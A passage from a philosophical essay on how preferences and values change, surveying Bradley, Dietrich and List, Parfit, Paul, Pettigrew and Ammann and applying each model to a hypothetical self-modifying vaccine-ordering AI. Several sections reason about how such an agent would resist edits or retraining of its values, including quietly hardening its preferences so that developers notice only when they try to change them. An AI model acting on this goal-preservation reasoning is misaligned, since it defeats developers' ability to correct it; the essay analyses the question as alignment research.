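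He also thinks that Bradley's model leaves out useful information about which preferences an agent lacks. Imagine two diners who both prefer Afghan to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese. Only the second has compared Afghan with Chinese, and she prefers Afghan. Both then come to prefer Chinese to Bangladeshi, and later Bangladeshi to Afghan. The first diner can accept both changes. The second has to give up either her new preference for Chinese over Bangladeshi or her old one for Afghan over Chinese. A desirability function gives every restaurant a number, so it compares Afghan with Chinese for both diners. Even with avatars, Bradley's model can't represent the first diner, whose preferences aren't circular but don't cover every pair.

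This criticism of Bradley's model is fair for isolated reversals. But Grüne-Yanoff considers only changes that begin with a single comparison and involve no new beliefs, and he acknowledges that this restriction largely puts the Bayesian model at a disadvantage. The minimal-change model has no probabilities and no measure of how much better one option is than another. It therefore couldn't reproduce the vaccine agent's table, in which a modest concern for children changes the order only once the evidence has also shifted.

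### When different reasons become salient

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, try to explain why preferences change in the first place. They suggest that people rank options by some of their properties and ignore the rest. The properties a person takes into account are the ones that are motivationally salient to her. She also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. If M is the set of salient properties, then:

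The agent weakly prefers x to y in state M if and only if x's properties in M rank at least as high as y's properties in M.

The weighing relation stays the same, and preferences change because different properties enter M or leave it.

Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate this in *Preference Change* with a student called Paris, who is choosing a university course. Medicine has a great professor but little mathematics. Physics has lots of mathematics but no great professor, and biology has neither. Her weighing relation ranks a course with both properties first, then one with only the professor, one with only the mathematics, and one with neither.

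| What is salient to Paris | Her preferences |
|---|---|
| Professor and mathematics | Medicine over physics, physics over biology |
| Professor only | Medicine over the other two, which are equal |
| Mathematics only | Physics over the other two, which are equal |
| Neither | All three are equal |

Paris can therefore come to prefer physics without learning anything about the courses. She only has to stop caring about who teaches them.

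Dietrich and List derive the model from two conditions. The first is that the agent is indifferent between two options that have the same salient properties. The second is that the agent's preference between two options stays the same when a property that neither option has becomes salient. They prove that an agent meets both conditions exactly when a single weighing relation can account for all its preferences. This result assumes that the properties shared by any two possible sets of salient properties also form a possible set of salient properties.

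An agent with a fixed weighing relation can still change a great deal. Dietrich and List consider a prisoner's dilemma in which two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose a player ranks outcomes by the total of the payoffs salient to her. If only her own payoff is salient, she does better by defecting whatever the other player does. If both payoffs are salient, cooperating gives her a total of 4 instead of 3 when the other player cooperates, and 3 instead of 2 when the other defects. The change in which payoffs are salient turns her from a selfish player into one who always cooperates, without changing her weighing relation.

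Considerations can also lose their salience. In *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, Dietrich and List describe a poor person who gradually becomes rich and stops caring about how things affect the poor, though he remembers all the facts about poverty. Learning doesn't usually work like this, because possibilities that evidence has ruled out don't normally come back.

In that earlier model, the agent gives each option a value on every dimension, such as price or safety, and adds up only the values on the salient dimensions. Suppose the vaccine agent works this way and values A at 68 for lives and −20 for side effects, and B at 60 for lives and 0 for side effects. If only lives are salient, it orders A. If a patient's complaint makes side effects also salient, A's total falls to 48 and the agent orders B. The side-effects edit would cause the same switch, but here the values the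 agent assigns on each dimension haven't changed.

Dietrich and List leave it to psychology to explain what makes a property salient. Without some assumption about this, their model could fit almost any behaviour. Even a modest assumption makes it testable. For example, if no more than three properties can be salient at once, there are at most eight combinations of them, so the agent can't sort its options into more than eight ranks.

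### Whether a change of salience is a change of values

Strohmaier and Messerli deny that the reason-based model describes fundamental preference change. In their view, Paris's preference for medicine is based on her weighing relation and what is salient to her, much as the preference for the left-hand lottery ticket was based on wanting to win and a belief about which ticket would win.

This argument assumes that the weighing relation is a kind of preference. Strohmaier and Messerli think it is, because the two are formally similar, and they report that Dietrich and List later called it a preference too. If Strohmaier and Messerli are right, a fundamental change would have to be a change in the weighing relation, which the model treats as stable. They imagine a version of Paris who ranks every combination of properties that includes mathematics below having neither property. Whatever becomes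 salient to her, she will never strictly prefer physics to medicine. But people who hate mathematics sometimes come to love it, and no principle of rationality forbids this.

On this reading, a change of salience is much like a standpoint change. In both, a fixed rule gives a different ranking because one of its inputs has changed. Dietrich and List suggest that each context gives the agent a different "lens" for seeing its options, and that its preferences between the options as it sees them may never change. They mention a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he expects the wine to tempt him once he is inside. He is in much the same position as Odysseus, or as the vaccine agent in month 0.

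The comparison works best for changes that come and go with the situation. When the man leaves the bar, he may again prefer not to drink, so his preference depends on where he is. The businessman's change is different if it lasts for the rest of his life. His new concern for charity guides everything he does, and knowing where he is or what the date is wouldn't be enough to predict his choices. If he never thought about the poor for forty years, it hardly matters in practice whether his weighing relation always ranked helping them above making money.

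Changes of standpoint and changes of salience also differ in what can cause them. Time passes whatever anyone does, and the vaccine agent can calculate in month 0 exactly how it will rank the two campaigns in month 8. Salience is a state of the agent that an advertiser or an engineer might alter. A change of salience is therefore structured like a change of standpoint, but if it lasts, it can affect behaviour as much as a change of values does.

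### How firmly an agent holds a preference

Strohmaier and Messerli introduce their own model with two medical students, Paris and Doyle, who prefer medicine to physics by the same amount. Early in the course, they see a patient die. Both already knew that patients die and had a good idea of how it would feel, so the death teaches them nothing relevant. Doyle now prefers physics and switches to it, but Paris stays in medicine.

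On this account, commitment distinguishes them. Commitment is how much it takes to change a preference, which is separate from how strong the preference is. A fickle lover may want someone desperately on Monday and someone else on Wednesday. Most people only slightly prefer having $1,010 in their bank account to having $1,000, but it would take something like conversion to a religion of poverty to reverse that preference.

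The inputs are the agent's present ranking, its commitment to each preference in the ranking, and an experience. An experience has two parts, the preferences it suggests and its intensity. The patient's death suggests preferring physics to medicine and has an intensity of 7. The model then compares all the consistent rankings that include the suggested preference. For each one, it adds up the agent's commitments to the preferences that the agent would have to abandon, and it selects the ranking with the lowest total. The agent adopts this ranking if and only if:

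Intensity of the experience > total commitment to the abandoned preferences

Doyle's commitment to preferring medicine is 6, so an experience of intensity 7 overturns it. Paris's commitment is 8, so she keeps her preference.

With a third course, the rest of the ranking matters too. Suppose Doyle ranks medicine first, biology second and physics third, with a commitment of 6 to medicine over physics, 3 to medicine over biology and 2 to biology over physics. If he moved physics to the top, he would abandon his preferences for medicine and biology over physics, a total commitment of 6 + 2 = 8. If he moved medicine to the bottom, he would abandon his preferences for medicine over physics and biology, a total commitment of 6 + 3 = 9. The smaller total is 8, so an experience of intensity 7 is no longer enough and he stays in medicine. If biology had been his last choice, he could have put physics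 first, medicine second and biology third by abandoning only his preference for medicine over physics, a commitment of 6.

The two rankings that require the least change for Doyle each reverse two comparisons, as the diner's did, and the minimal-change model treats them as equally good unless someone supplies a priority index. Appealing to commitments breaks the tie with a fact that was already true of Doyle before the patient died. It also allows for the possibility that nothing changes. The minimal-change model takes the new preference as given, so it can't distinguish Doyle from Paris.

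Strohmaier and Messerli think rational agents should have some commitments that protect their preferences from change. If a student reconsidered her degree every time she got a paper cut from a philosophy journal, she would never finish it. A commitment could be either a separate mental state that guards a preference or the preference's own resistance to change. They compare this with a porcelain plate that survives a journey either because someone packed it well or because the plate is tough. The model works the same way on both views.

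The main difficulty is measurement. Comparing 7 with 6 makes sense only if intensity and commitment are on the same scale. To say that Paris and Doyle had the same experience, we also need the scale to be the same for both. Without an independent measure of intensity, the explanation is circular, because the only evidence that the death was intense enough to change Doyle's mind is that it did. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest approximating intensity by how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, but they accept that measuring it independently will be hard, and that psychologists still have to find out whether people have commitments that work this way. A simpler version with only low, medium and high levels would make weaker assumptions, but it would still have to compare experiences with commitments.

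The model also fits experiences better than it fits physical interference. Strohmaier and Messerli argue that heroin, brain damage and pregnancy probably change fundamental preferences by acting on the nervous system, but concede that perhaps none of these models describes such changes well. This gap matters for software because retraining acts directly on an AI's weights. It need not resemble an experience that suggests a new preference, which the rest of the system can then accept or resist.

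### What a self-modifying agent would protect

None of these philosophers applies his model to software that edits itself. Applying the models to such software gives different answers about what it would have to keep fixed to preserve its goals.

On Bradley's model, a goal-preserving AI would protect the desirabilities from which its other evaluations follow. The vaccine agent should accept the report about strain X and refuse the extra 15 points for saving children. With its new credences and old values, A is still worth 64 and B is worth 62.5. An agent that accepted both changes would order B and lose 1.5 expected lives by its original measure.

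Under the minimal-change model, the agent protects its ranking, but the smallest change to a ranking isn't always the least harmful. Suppose there is a third vaccine, C, worth only 10 lives, and a programmer insists that the agent rank C above A. The agent could rank B first, then C, then A, or it could rank C first, then A, then B. Both options reverse two comparisons, so they are equally small changes under the model. But the first would lead the agent to order B, which by its present values saves 8 fewer lives than A, and the second would lead it to order C, which saves 58 fewer. An agent that cared about its present goals would strongly prefer the first.

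If the agent's goals lie in a weighing relation, protecting that relation is not enough to protect the goals. Anyone who could stop lives from being salient could make the agent ignore lives without changing how it weighs anything. So the agent would have reason to protect its attention too, but it is unclear whether it should keep its attention as it is or start noticing side effects. If it judges only by lives, which are all that is salient to it now, it should reject the change because noticing side effects would lead to the loss of 8 lives. But if it judges by everything in its weighing relation, it has been making a mistake by overlooking side effects. Dietrich and List allow that there may be properties an agent ought to consider, but their model leaves identifying them to a separate moral or practical theory.

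Doyle could have protected his preference for medicine by raising his commitment to it from 6 to 8 before he met any patients. His ranking would have stayed the same, and so would all his choices until the patient died. A self-modifying agent could do this for every basic preference it has and lose nothing by the standard of its present goals. Developers who compared its choices before and after the edit would find no difference, and might discover the edit only when they tried to change those preferences.

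## Which changes of value an agent can endorse

A young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

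Parfit told this story in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) and again in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In middle age the man loses his ideals, asks his wife to revoke the document, and declares that he releases her from her promise.

The young man reasons much as the vaccine agent does when someone offers to edit its utility function. He predicts what his later self would do, judges it by his present values and takes steps to prevent it. If every agent should reason this way, none could welcome a change in its basic evaluations, except as a concession in a bargain or to escape a threat. Yet people expect marriage, work or a long stay abroad to alter what they care about, usually without dread, and some look forward to it.

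### Whether present values should rule

Parfit contrasts the Russian with a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes. The friend can refuse when the smoker begs for one, because addiction impairs the smoker's judgement. The middle-aged Russian is of sound mind, and most of us think that such a person can always release someone from a promise made to him. Similarly, if a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later order, but then orders a retreat, they should retreat. So the wife can consider herself bound only if she thinks that the man now asking her is, in some sense, not the man she promised. She may well think so, because it was the young man she loved and married.

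That doesn't show which of the two men has the better values. In the 1973 version, the young man asks his wife to regard her future husband as only his "later self". In the 1984 version, he says "corrupted later self", which assumes that his current values are the better ones.

Parfit defends giving priority to present values with an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A young man values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. If he regards both sets of values as tastes, he should keep his options open, perhaps by not signing petitions that would embarrass him later. But if he thinks his future values are contemptible, he can't give them the same weight as his present ones. Parfit concludes that where reasons rest on values or ideals, a rational person must give priority to those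 he now accepts. He compares this with belief, where someone can honestly say that a claim is true although he used to doubt it, but not that it is true although he doubts it now.

The argument works better for ideals than for tastes. If the young Russian expects to take up fishing in middle age, he has some reason to buy a house near a river, even if fishing bores him now. He has no similar reason to accommodate a contempt for peasants that he expects to develop later.

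Perhaps the young Russian should defer to his older self because people grow wiser. Parfit replies that if you can predict a particular change of mind, and already think it will be an improvement, you have in effect changed your mind. This reply covers only changes that someone can foresee in detail. The vaccine agent trusts a laboratory test without knowing the result, and a person might trust her future judgement in the same way. But the agent knows how often the test is wrong, whereas nobody has measured how reliable people's judgement about land ownership is in middle age. Judgement may also get worse with age, as Parfit observes that many poets make worse and worse selections of their own poems in successive editions.

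A sceptic might still ask why the young man should assume that he is more likely to be right now than at other times. Parfit grants that this objection has some force, but replies that it is equally arrogant to assume that one's own values are more likely to be right than other people's. If the young man takes the objection seriously, he should consult every well-informed and rational person, and his older self would be only one of them.

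The older man may also have a moral complaint, since he will live without the estates. Parfit discusses a boy who starts to smoke, hardly caring that he may suffer for it fifty years later. Like future generations, the boy's future self has no vote and cannot defend himself, and Parfit argues that it is wrong to treat him this way. The Russian at least disinherits his future self for the sake of the peasants. This kind of complaint would not affect the vaccine agent's choices, because its utility function gives no weight to its successors' interests.

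However, if people should act on their present values, the older man should act on his too. Parfit imagines spending fifty years working to save Venice and then losing all interest in the city. Few people think he would have to keep paying into the Venice fund because of what he used to want, when he no longer wants to save the city and never will again. By the same reasoning, the middle-aged Russian may try to get out of the document. Under this principle, the young man should bind his later self and the later self should try to escape, so the outcome depends on which of them has control at the right time.

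### When nobody can know the new values in advance

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that a person cannot evaluate some changes in the ordinary way before going through them. These experiences change the person's core preferences and also teach them what the experience is like, which they could not have learned any other way. Paul's main example is having a first child.

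To choose rationally in the ordinary way, a prospective parent would have to assign a utility to each possible life. Paul thinks that people do this by imagining how each life would feel. But only a parent knows what being a parent is like, and becoming one may also change how much a person cares about her career or her freedom. The prospective parent therefore can't assign a utility to life as a parent, or calculate the expected utility of choosing it. Paul suggests that she instead ask whether she wants to discover what the new life, and the new self, would be like.

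Several philosophers think a person can still calculate the expected utility of such a choice by asking people who have already made it. If 40% of similar parents give parenthood a utility of 2 and the rest give it 4, its expected utility is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. Paul objects that such averages are too coarse to predict how a particular person will feel, and that a choice based on them would not be authentically hers.

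Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli reply that the unknown part may not matter enough to change the answer. Suppose someone's decision depends 40% on her partner's wishes, 35% on money and 25% on what parenthood will feel like. Her partner wants a child, and money favours neither side, so its weight is split equally. Having a child then scores at least 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575 out of 1, even if the experience counts entirely against it, while remaining childless scores at most 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425. This answers the first half of Paul's problem well, but the second half less well, because parenthood might also change the weights. Reuter and Messerli found that parents reported weights similar to those of people without children, though their critics suspect that people underrate whatever they find hard to evaluate.

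The nobleman doesn't face the first half of the problem. He has presumably met plenty of landowners. He can foresee quite well what he might become, and he objects to it because he understands it.

A software agent may be in a similar position. The vaccine agent needs to know what an agent with the side-effects edit would order, and it can find out a good deal by running an edited copy on records of past outbreaks. It doesn't care how the edit would feel, if it would feel like anything. Predicting a successor's behaviour may be very hard, but that is ordinary uncertainty, which expected utility can handle.

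### Averaging over past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew writes that he spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. His present values might have favored remaining childless, while the values he would have as a parent might have favored adopting. He came to think that he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values, and that the collective should decide.

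The rule he proposes in his book *Choosing for Changing Selves* keeps the person's current credences but replaces her current utility function with a weighted average:

U(o) = w₁ × U_past(o) + w₂ × U_now(o) + w₃ × U_future(o)

The weights add up to 1. The person then maximises expected utility, using this average as the utility of each outcome o. If she is unsure what her future self will value, she can divide the future weight among several possible future selves.

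Suppose the young Russian ignores his past and gives himself a weight of 0.6 and his older self 0.4.

| | Young man (0.6) | Older man (0.4) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The peasants get the land | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| He keeps the land | 0 | 8 | 3.2 |

He should sign the document. If signing has no downside, he doesn't need to know how likely his ideals are to fade, because the document matters only if they fade. He would be right not to sign if his own weight were below about 0.44.

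Pettigrew leaves people a lot of freedom in choosing how much weight to give their past and future selves, but he offers some guidance. Following Parfit's account of connected selves, he allows them to give less weight to a self that shares fewer memories and beliefs with the present one. He also gives more weight to selves whose values are close to the present self's, since a person who acts on values she despises will feel alienated from what she does. A past self may have earned some weight by making sacrifices. All this favours the young Russian, whose older self has rejected what he cares about most.

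But the older man can use the same formula. If he weights his own values at 0.6 and his younger self's at 0.4, giving the land away is worth 4 and keeping it is worth 4.8, so he should try to revoke the document. Averaging makes the dispute milder, because each man gives some weight to the other's values, but it doesn't settle it.

The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs objects that the calculation compares numbers that have no common scale. Doubling all of a person's utilities changes none of his choices, so the older man's 8 could equally be 16. Keeping the land would then be worth 6.4 on the young man's weights, so he should not sign. The formula needs an independent way to measure how much each self cares.

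This becomes a serious weakness when an agent can write its successor's utility function. Suppose the vaccine agent considers the edit that scores everything at 100. The result is worth only 64 by its present function, but with weights of 0.6 on the present function and 0.4 on the future one, the average is 78.4, which beats the 68 the agent gets by staying as it is. Any future weight above one ninth would favor the edit. Pettigrew could reply that such an alien successor deserves less weight than that. He was also writing about people, who can't simply decide how satisfied their future selves will be.

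### Growing into a value

Parfit's young man, like the people in many of these examples, makes his choice on a single day. Agnes Callard thinks people more often acquire values gradually, by working towards them, which she calls aspiration. A student may take a class in music appreciation because she suspects there is something in classical music that she can't yet hear. She couldn't explain what is good about it, so she doesn't have an enthusiast's reasons for listening, but she isn't indifferent. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic", meaning they rest on a partial grasp of a value she expects to grasp better later.

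The student may need other incentives, such as a good mark or a bar of chocolate at the end of the symphony. But if she cared only about the mark, she would have no reason to go on listening after the exam. An aspirant would consider that a failure, because she already judges her own taste to be deficient. On this account, an agent can approve of a change in its values, on the basis of its present values, without being able to describe the change fully.

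The Russian does not aspire to become a landlord. Suppose instead that he half suspects there is some value in looking after one place for a lifetime, goes to live on the estate to find out, and gradually comes to care more about looking after it than about redistribution. He would still have lost his socialist ideals, but he would have taken part in the change, and his younger self would have had some reason to let it happen. His suspicion could be wrong, though. A recruit to a violent movement may also sense something noble in it that he doesn't yet fully appreciate.

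The vaccine agent may be unable to aspire to anything, because its utility function gives every outcome a definite number and the agent has no basis for suspecting that the number is too low. To aspire, it would have to treat the function as an imperfect guide to something else, such as what is good for patients. Revising the function would then look more like learning, because the agent would be correcting a belief about what it had valued all along.

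People often encourage themselves through a change by thinking they will be glad of it later. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has examined when this is a good reason. Someone choosing between working on a paper and going to a film may reason that tomorrow she will be glad if she worked and sorry if she didn't, which seems sensible. But suppose the parents of a deaf baby can have the child's hearing restored and decide against it, expecting to love the deaf adult he becomes and to be glad they didn't make him a very different person. They may be right, and their gladness may even be reasonable, but it doesn't show that they should refuse the treatment.

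Harman's explanation is that people can reasonably be attached to what they have, even if an alternative would have been better. The parents would have been just as glad of the treatment if they had chosen it. Their future gladness comes from the attachment that the choice creates, so it isn't evidence that the choice is right. The woman with the paper is different because her gladness tomorrow will reflect something she cares about today.

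If the Russian leaves the document unsigned, he will probably be glad of it in middle age, when he has the estates and no longer cares about the peasants. By Harman's reasoning, this later approval gives his younger self no reason to leave it unsigned. Likewise, the vaccine agent's successor would be as satisfied as it could be with the edit that scores everything at 100, but this gives the agent no reason to make the edit.

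### What the usual decision models leave out

Spohn argues in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* that no single rule for handling preference change can work in every case if it uses only credences and utilities. Economists usually represent a foreseen change of preference as a tree, and treat each choice point as a separate agent with its own options, credences and utilities. Under Strotz's rule of consistent planning, an agent predicts what each later agent will choose and picks the best option given those predictions. Under another rule, resolute choice, the first agent fixes a plan that the later ones carry out. Spohn thinks that each rule is reasonable in some cases. He tells two different stories about the same tree to show that it doesn't contain enough information to choose between the rules.

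He does this first for a change of belief. A patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. Treatment is worth 2 if he has the disease and −2 if he doesn't. Going without treatment is worth −10 if he has the disease and 2 if he doesn't. Without more information, he should take the treatment, which has an expected value of 0, compared with −4 for going without. But he should first take a free test that has a 25% chance of proving that he has the disease, a 25% chance of proving that he doesn't, and a 50% chance of revealing nothing.

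In the other story, a traveller knows that his train leaves at either 8 or 11. Going to the station early or late has the same payoffs as accepting or refusing the treatment. Tonight he can write down both times. If he doesn't, he has a 50% chance of remembering both in the morning, a 25% chance of remembering only 8 and a 25% chance of remembering only 11. He should obviously write them down, although his possible future credences are exactly like the patient's. Spohn concludes that no rule for such trees can be right about both men.

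This pair of examples is less damaging than it looks. The test makes the patient certain only of the truth, so it is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. What the traveller forgets presumably doesn't depend on when the train actually leaves. When he remembers only 11, he will go late and miss his train half the time, so forgetting is worth 0.25 × −4 = −1. A tree that recorded how the later beliefs were connected with the facts would distinguish the two cases. Spohn grants that finer models might handle his examples, but he expects that someone could then construct harder ones.

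His examples of a change in basic evaluations are harder to answer. Late one evening, a man is reading a beautifully made travel brochure and badly wants a holiday that costs €3,000. He can decide now to book it in the morning, or sleep on it and see whether the excitement lasts. On another occasion, he is about to walk down a street of hawkers. He thinks their goods are worth less than €5, and he can ignore the sellers or listen and perhaps let them change his mind.

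| | Keep the present preference | Leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| What happens later | He does what he now prefers | Equal chance that he still prefers it or has reversed |
| Value by his present utilities | 1 | 0.5 |

An agent that judges by its present utilities will commit itself in both cases. Many people would ignore the hawkers but take time to think about the brochure. No hidden fact here, like the departure time, could explain why one later preference is more trustworthy than another.

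Spohn suggests that the missing information is whether the person regards the later situation as superior or inferior for making the decision. He may expect to be more sober in the morning, but less so after ten minutes with a persistent salesman. This judgment need not be objective, since someone else may have learned to trust his rare excitements over his boring sobriety. By using the word "corrupted", the young Russian judges middle age to be an inferior situation. Spohn does not claim to know how a decision rule should use such judgments, but they give an agent's present values a way to approve in advance of a good position from which to reconsider them.

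### Changes that present values ask for

An agent can endorse some changes without trusting its later self, because its present preferences already favour them. Repairing inconsistent preferences is one example. The stamp collector whose preferences run in a circle would rather keep the money she loses on her swaps, so she has reason to break the circle. But wanting to stop losing money gives her no reason to drop one preference in the circle rather than another.

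Incomplete preferences can also leave an agent worse off. Suppose a student can't rank biology against sociology. She has a place to study biology with a £1,000 grant, exchanges it for a place in sociology, and then exchanges that for a place in biology without the grant. Neither exchange went against her preferences, but she ends up with something she ranks below what she started with. She could prevent this by making up her mind between the subjects. She could also leave her preferences as they are and resolve never to accept an option worse than one she has already given up. Her present preferences give her a reason to do one or the other, but no reason to settle on biology rather than sociology.

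Sometimes the existing preferences do settle the answer. If a reader prefers Melville to Shakespeare and Shakespeare to Goethe but has never compared Melville with Goethe, consistency requires her to prefer Melville. The Russian's loss of his ideals is not a repair of either kind, because his wish to give the land away was neither inconsistent nor incomplete.

An agent may also have second-order preferences, which are preferences about its own preferences. Harry Frankfurt described a drug addict who wants the drug but also wants not to want it. A treatment that removed his craving would change a basic preference, and he would welcome the change beforehand. Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed that people facing life-changing decisions should rely on second-order preferences and ask which person they would rather be.

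Second-order preferences help more with the addict's case than with the Russian's. The young Russian prefers to remain a socialist, and his older self may be relieved that he no longer is one. Second-order preferences can change along with first-order ones, so each self will use his own to defend his position. It is also unclear why second-order preferences should always override first-order ones. A man brought up to be ashamed of a harmless desire may want to lose it and be worse off if he does. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) warns that a weak preference about preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary one.

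The same paper adds "preference-change preferences", which concern how one comes to want things. Many people accept changes that come from learning or from deliberately shaping their own character, but object to manipulation or an addiction someone else induced. A person can hold such a view without knowing what she will eventually want, so the young Russian could have used it to write a better document.

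### Legitimate and illegitimate change

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains why we can't use better information to choose between old and new values. When someone's informed preferences change through drift, choice or transformation, the new ones are no more informed or rational than the old. The paper, which cites work by the researcher Nora Ammann, concludes that an AI system meant to help such a person without steering her preferences in undesirable ways needs to distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

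In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Ammann applies the distinction to the way a change comes about. She takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where people can ask whether a government came to power properly without asking whether its policies are good. She imagines three people who come to love jazz. The first suspects, much like Callard's student, that he is missing something, and spends weeks listening attentively. The second joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. The third watches whatever videos a recommendation system offers and becomes obsessed.

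Ammann considers the first change largely legitimate, the second largely illegitimate and the third a mixture. She proposes two criteria: how far the person directs the process, and whether they can still slow, stop or redirect it. She presents these as a starting point and allows that legitimacy may come in degrees.

Parfit doesn't say how the Russian loses his ideals. If comfort and flattering company wear them away without his noticing, the change does badly by both criteria. If he re-examines them over several years, and could have stopped at any time, it does well. The document he signed treats the two alike. Ammann also warns against this mistake in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, arguing that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in human values nor prevent legitimate ones. The young man could instead have asked his wife to refuse if wealth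 had merely made him comfortable, but to consent if he had reached a different view through reflection. She would then have had to work out which had happened, relying mainly on her husband's account.

Some acceptable changes fail the criteria. One reader compared them to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. Ammann granted that her standard would sometimes rule out good results. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button somehow respected how each person came to change. But she thought giving up the standard risked much worse results.

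Ammann designed the criteria for people, and they give strange results for software that can edit itself. If the vaccine agent decides to score every outcome at 100, it directs the whole process and can stop at any point before it saves the file. Both criteria therefore count the change as legitimate, even though it is bad by the agent's present goals. If its developers retrain it to take account of side effects, the agent doesn't direct the process and, if it is corrigible, doesn't try to stop them. That change fails both criteria, although the developers have good reason to make it.

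The criteria are also values, so they can change too. A woman who joins the cult may come to believe that her old wish to decide things for herself was vanity, and by her new criteria her conversion would be entirely proper. To prevent a change from being justified by the criteria it produced, one can require that every change, including a change to the criteria, satisfy the criteria the person held before it. A constitution can similarly require that its rules for amendment be amended only by those rules.

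This still allows values to drift. Each change could satisfy the criteria in force at the time, yet the person could end up with criteria they would have found appalling at the start. An agent that checks only how each change comes about can drift in this way. The realistic agents that Everitt and colleagues describe avoid this because they judge the whole series of changes by their first utility function.

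## Whether the sources can be told apart

An engineer finds that the vaccine agent, which ordered vaccine A last month, now orders vaccine B. She should let the order stand if the agent has learned something about the strains, but she should probably stop it if someone has altered the agent's values. The switch could also come from a change of standpoint, meaning the agent's time or location. She can check this fairly easily by setting its clock and location back to last month's, leaving its memory alone and running it again. If it goes back to ordering A, the new preference probably came from the change of standpoint.

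Telling a change of belief from a change of values is harder. An agent that accepts the first and refuses the second has the same problem as the engineer when it inspects a proposed successor.

### Two descriptions of the same choices

Suppose the engineer knows what the agent would order in any situation, but can't look inside it. On the original description, it has a credence of 0.6 in strain X and 0.4 in strain Y, and it counts every life equally. On another description, its credences are 0.3 and 0.7, and it counts each life saved as two lives if strain X is spreading and as four-sevenths of a life if strain Y is.

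| | Strain X (0.3) | Strain Y (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine A | 200 | 11.4 | 68 |
| Vaccine B | 80 | 51.4 | 60 |

The totals are the same as before because the changes in probability and utility cancel. Under strain X, the probability is halved and the utilities are doubled. Under strain Y, the probability is multiplied by 7/4 and the utilities are divided by 7/4. The changes would cancel for any other vaccine too, so the engineer can't tell the two descriptions apart by offering the agent more options.

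Utilities that depend on which possibility is true are called state-dependent. People seem to have them. A man who pays a lot for fire insurance may think a fire is likely, or he may think money would be worth much more to him if he had just lost his house.

Watching the agent learn doesn't help tell the sources apart either. Suppose the unreliable laboratory test points to strain Y. On the first description, the agent's credence in strain X falls to 0.3, and vaccines A and B are worth 44 and 75. On the second, its credence falls from 0.3 to 0.11, and they are worth 32 and 54.5. Both values are 27% lower on the second description, so the agent orders B either way.

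The usual solution is to assume that a prize is worth the same whichever possibility is true. This assumption selects the first description, and it is reasonable if the programmers wrote a function that counts lives and nobody has changed it since. It doesn't help the engineer, because she wants to know whether the function has been changed.

*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) proposes also using the preferences the agent would have if the possibilities had some hypothetical set of probabilities, and requires these to be consistent with its actual preferences. For example, the engineer could ask which vaccine the agent would order if each strain had a probability of 0.5. On the first description, vaccine A would then be worth 60 and B 65, so the agent would choose B. On the second, A would be worth 105.7 and B 65.7, so it would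 choose A.

This works only if the agent answers using the probabilities it is told to suppose. According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), the 1983 system also depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee a unique set of beliefs, although a related system by Karni and Schmeidler does.

A later version, *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), adds a second ranking, over lotteries whose prizes combine a possibility with an outcome, such as "strain X spreads and 100 people live". If this ranking agrees with the agent's ordinary preferences within each possibility, it can separate the agent's beliefs from its values. But nobody can choose which strain spreads, so an observer can't learn the second ranking just by watching what the agent orders.

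### Rotating probability into value

Beliefs and values are even harder to separate in the decision theory that Bradley uses for his rules of learning. Richard Jeffrey developed this theory with the mathematician Ethan Bolker. It starts from an agent's ranking of claims, including claims about what the agent will do, and derives a probability and a desirability for each claim. Usually, more than one set of probabilities and desirabilities fits the ranking.

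Abram Demski explains why with a picture in *Probability is real and value is complex*, crediting the idea to Scott Garrabrant and an earlier observation by Vladimir Nesov. Each claim is an arrow from a common starting point. The arrow's horizontal extent is the claim's probability, P, and its vertical extent is P times the claim's desirability, V. Its slope is therefore V, so the agent prefers claims with steeper arrows. If two claims can't both be true, adding their arrows gives the arrow for "one or the other".

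Now rotate the whole picture. As long as no arrow swings past the vertical, steeper arrows stay steeper and the arrows still add up correctly, so the picture represents the same preferences. But the widths and slopes are different. If the rotation is by an angle θ, the new values are:

P_new = P × (cos θ − V sin θ)

V_new = (V cos θ + sin θ) / (cos θ − V sin θ)

The new probabilities may no longer add up to 1, but dividing them all by their total fixes that without affecting the desirabilities.

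Demski imagines a traveller at a fork who doesn't know which of two worlds he is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a fairly nice village and the left path to a swamp. The traveller thinks the worlds are equally likely, and he hasn't yet decided which way to go. This is what happens if we rotate the picture by 30 degrees:

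| World and path | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left path | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Left World, right path | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Right World, left path | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right World, right path | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

The left path was originally worth 0.25 and the right path −0.25. They are now worth 0.97 and 0.29, so he still goes left. But under the new description, he believes going left would make it about 75% likely that he is in Right World.

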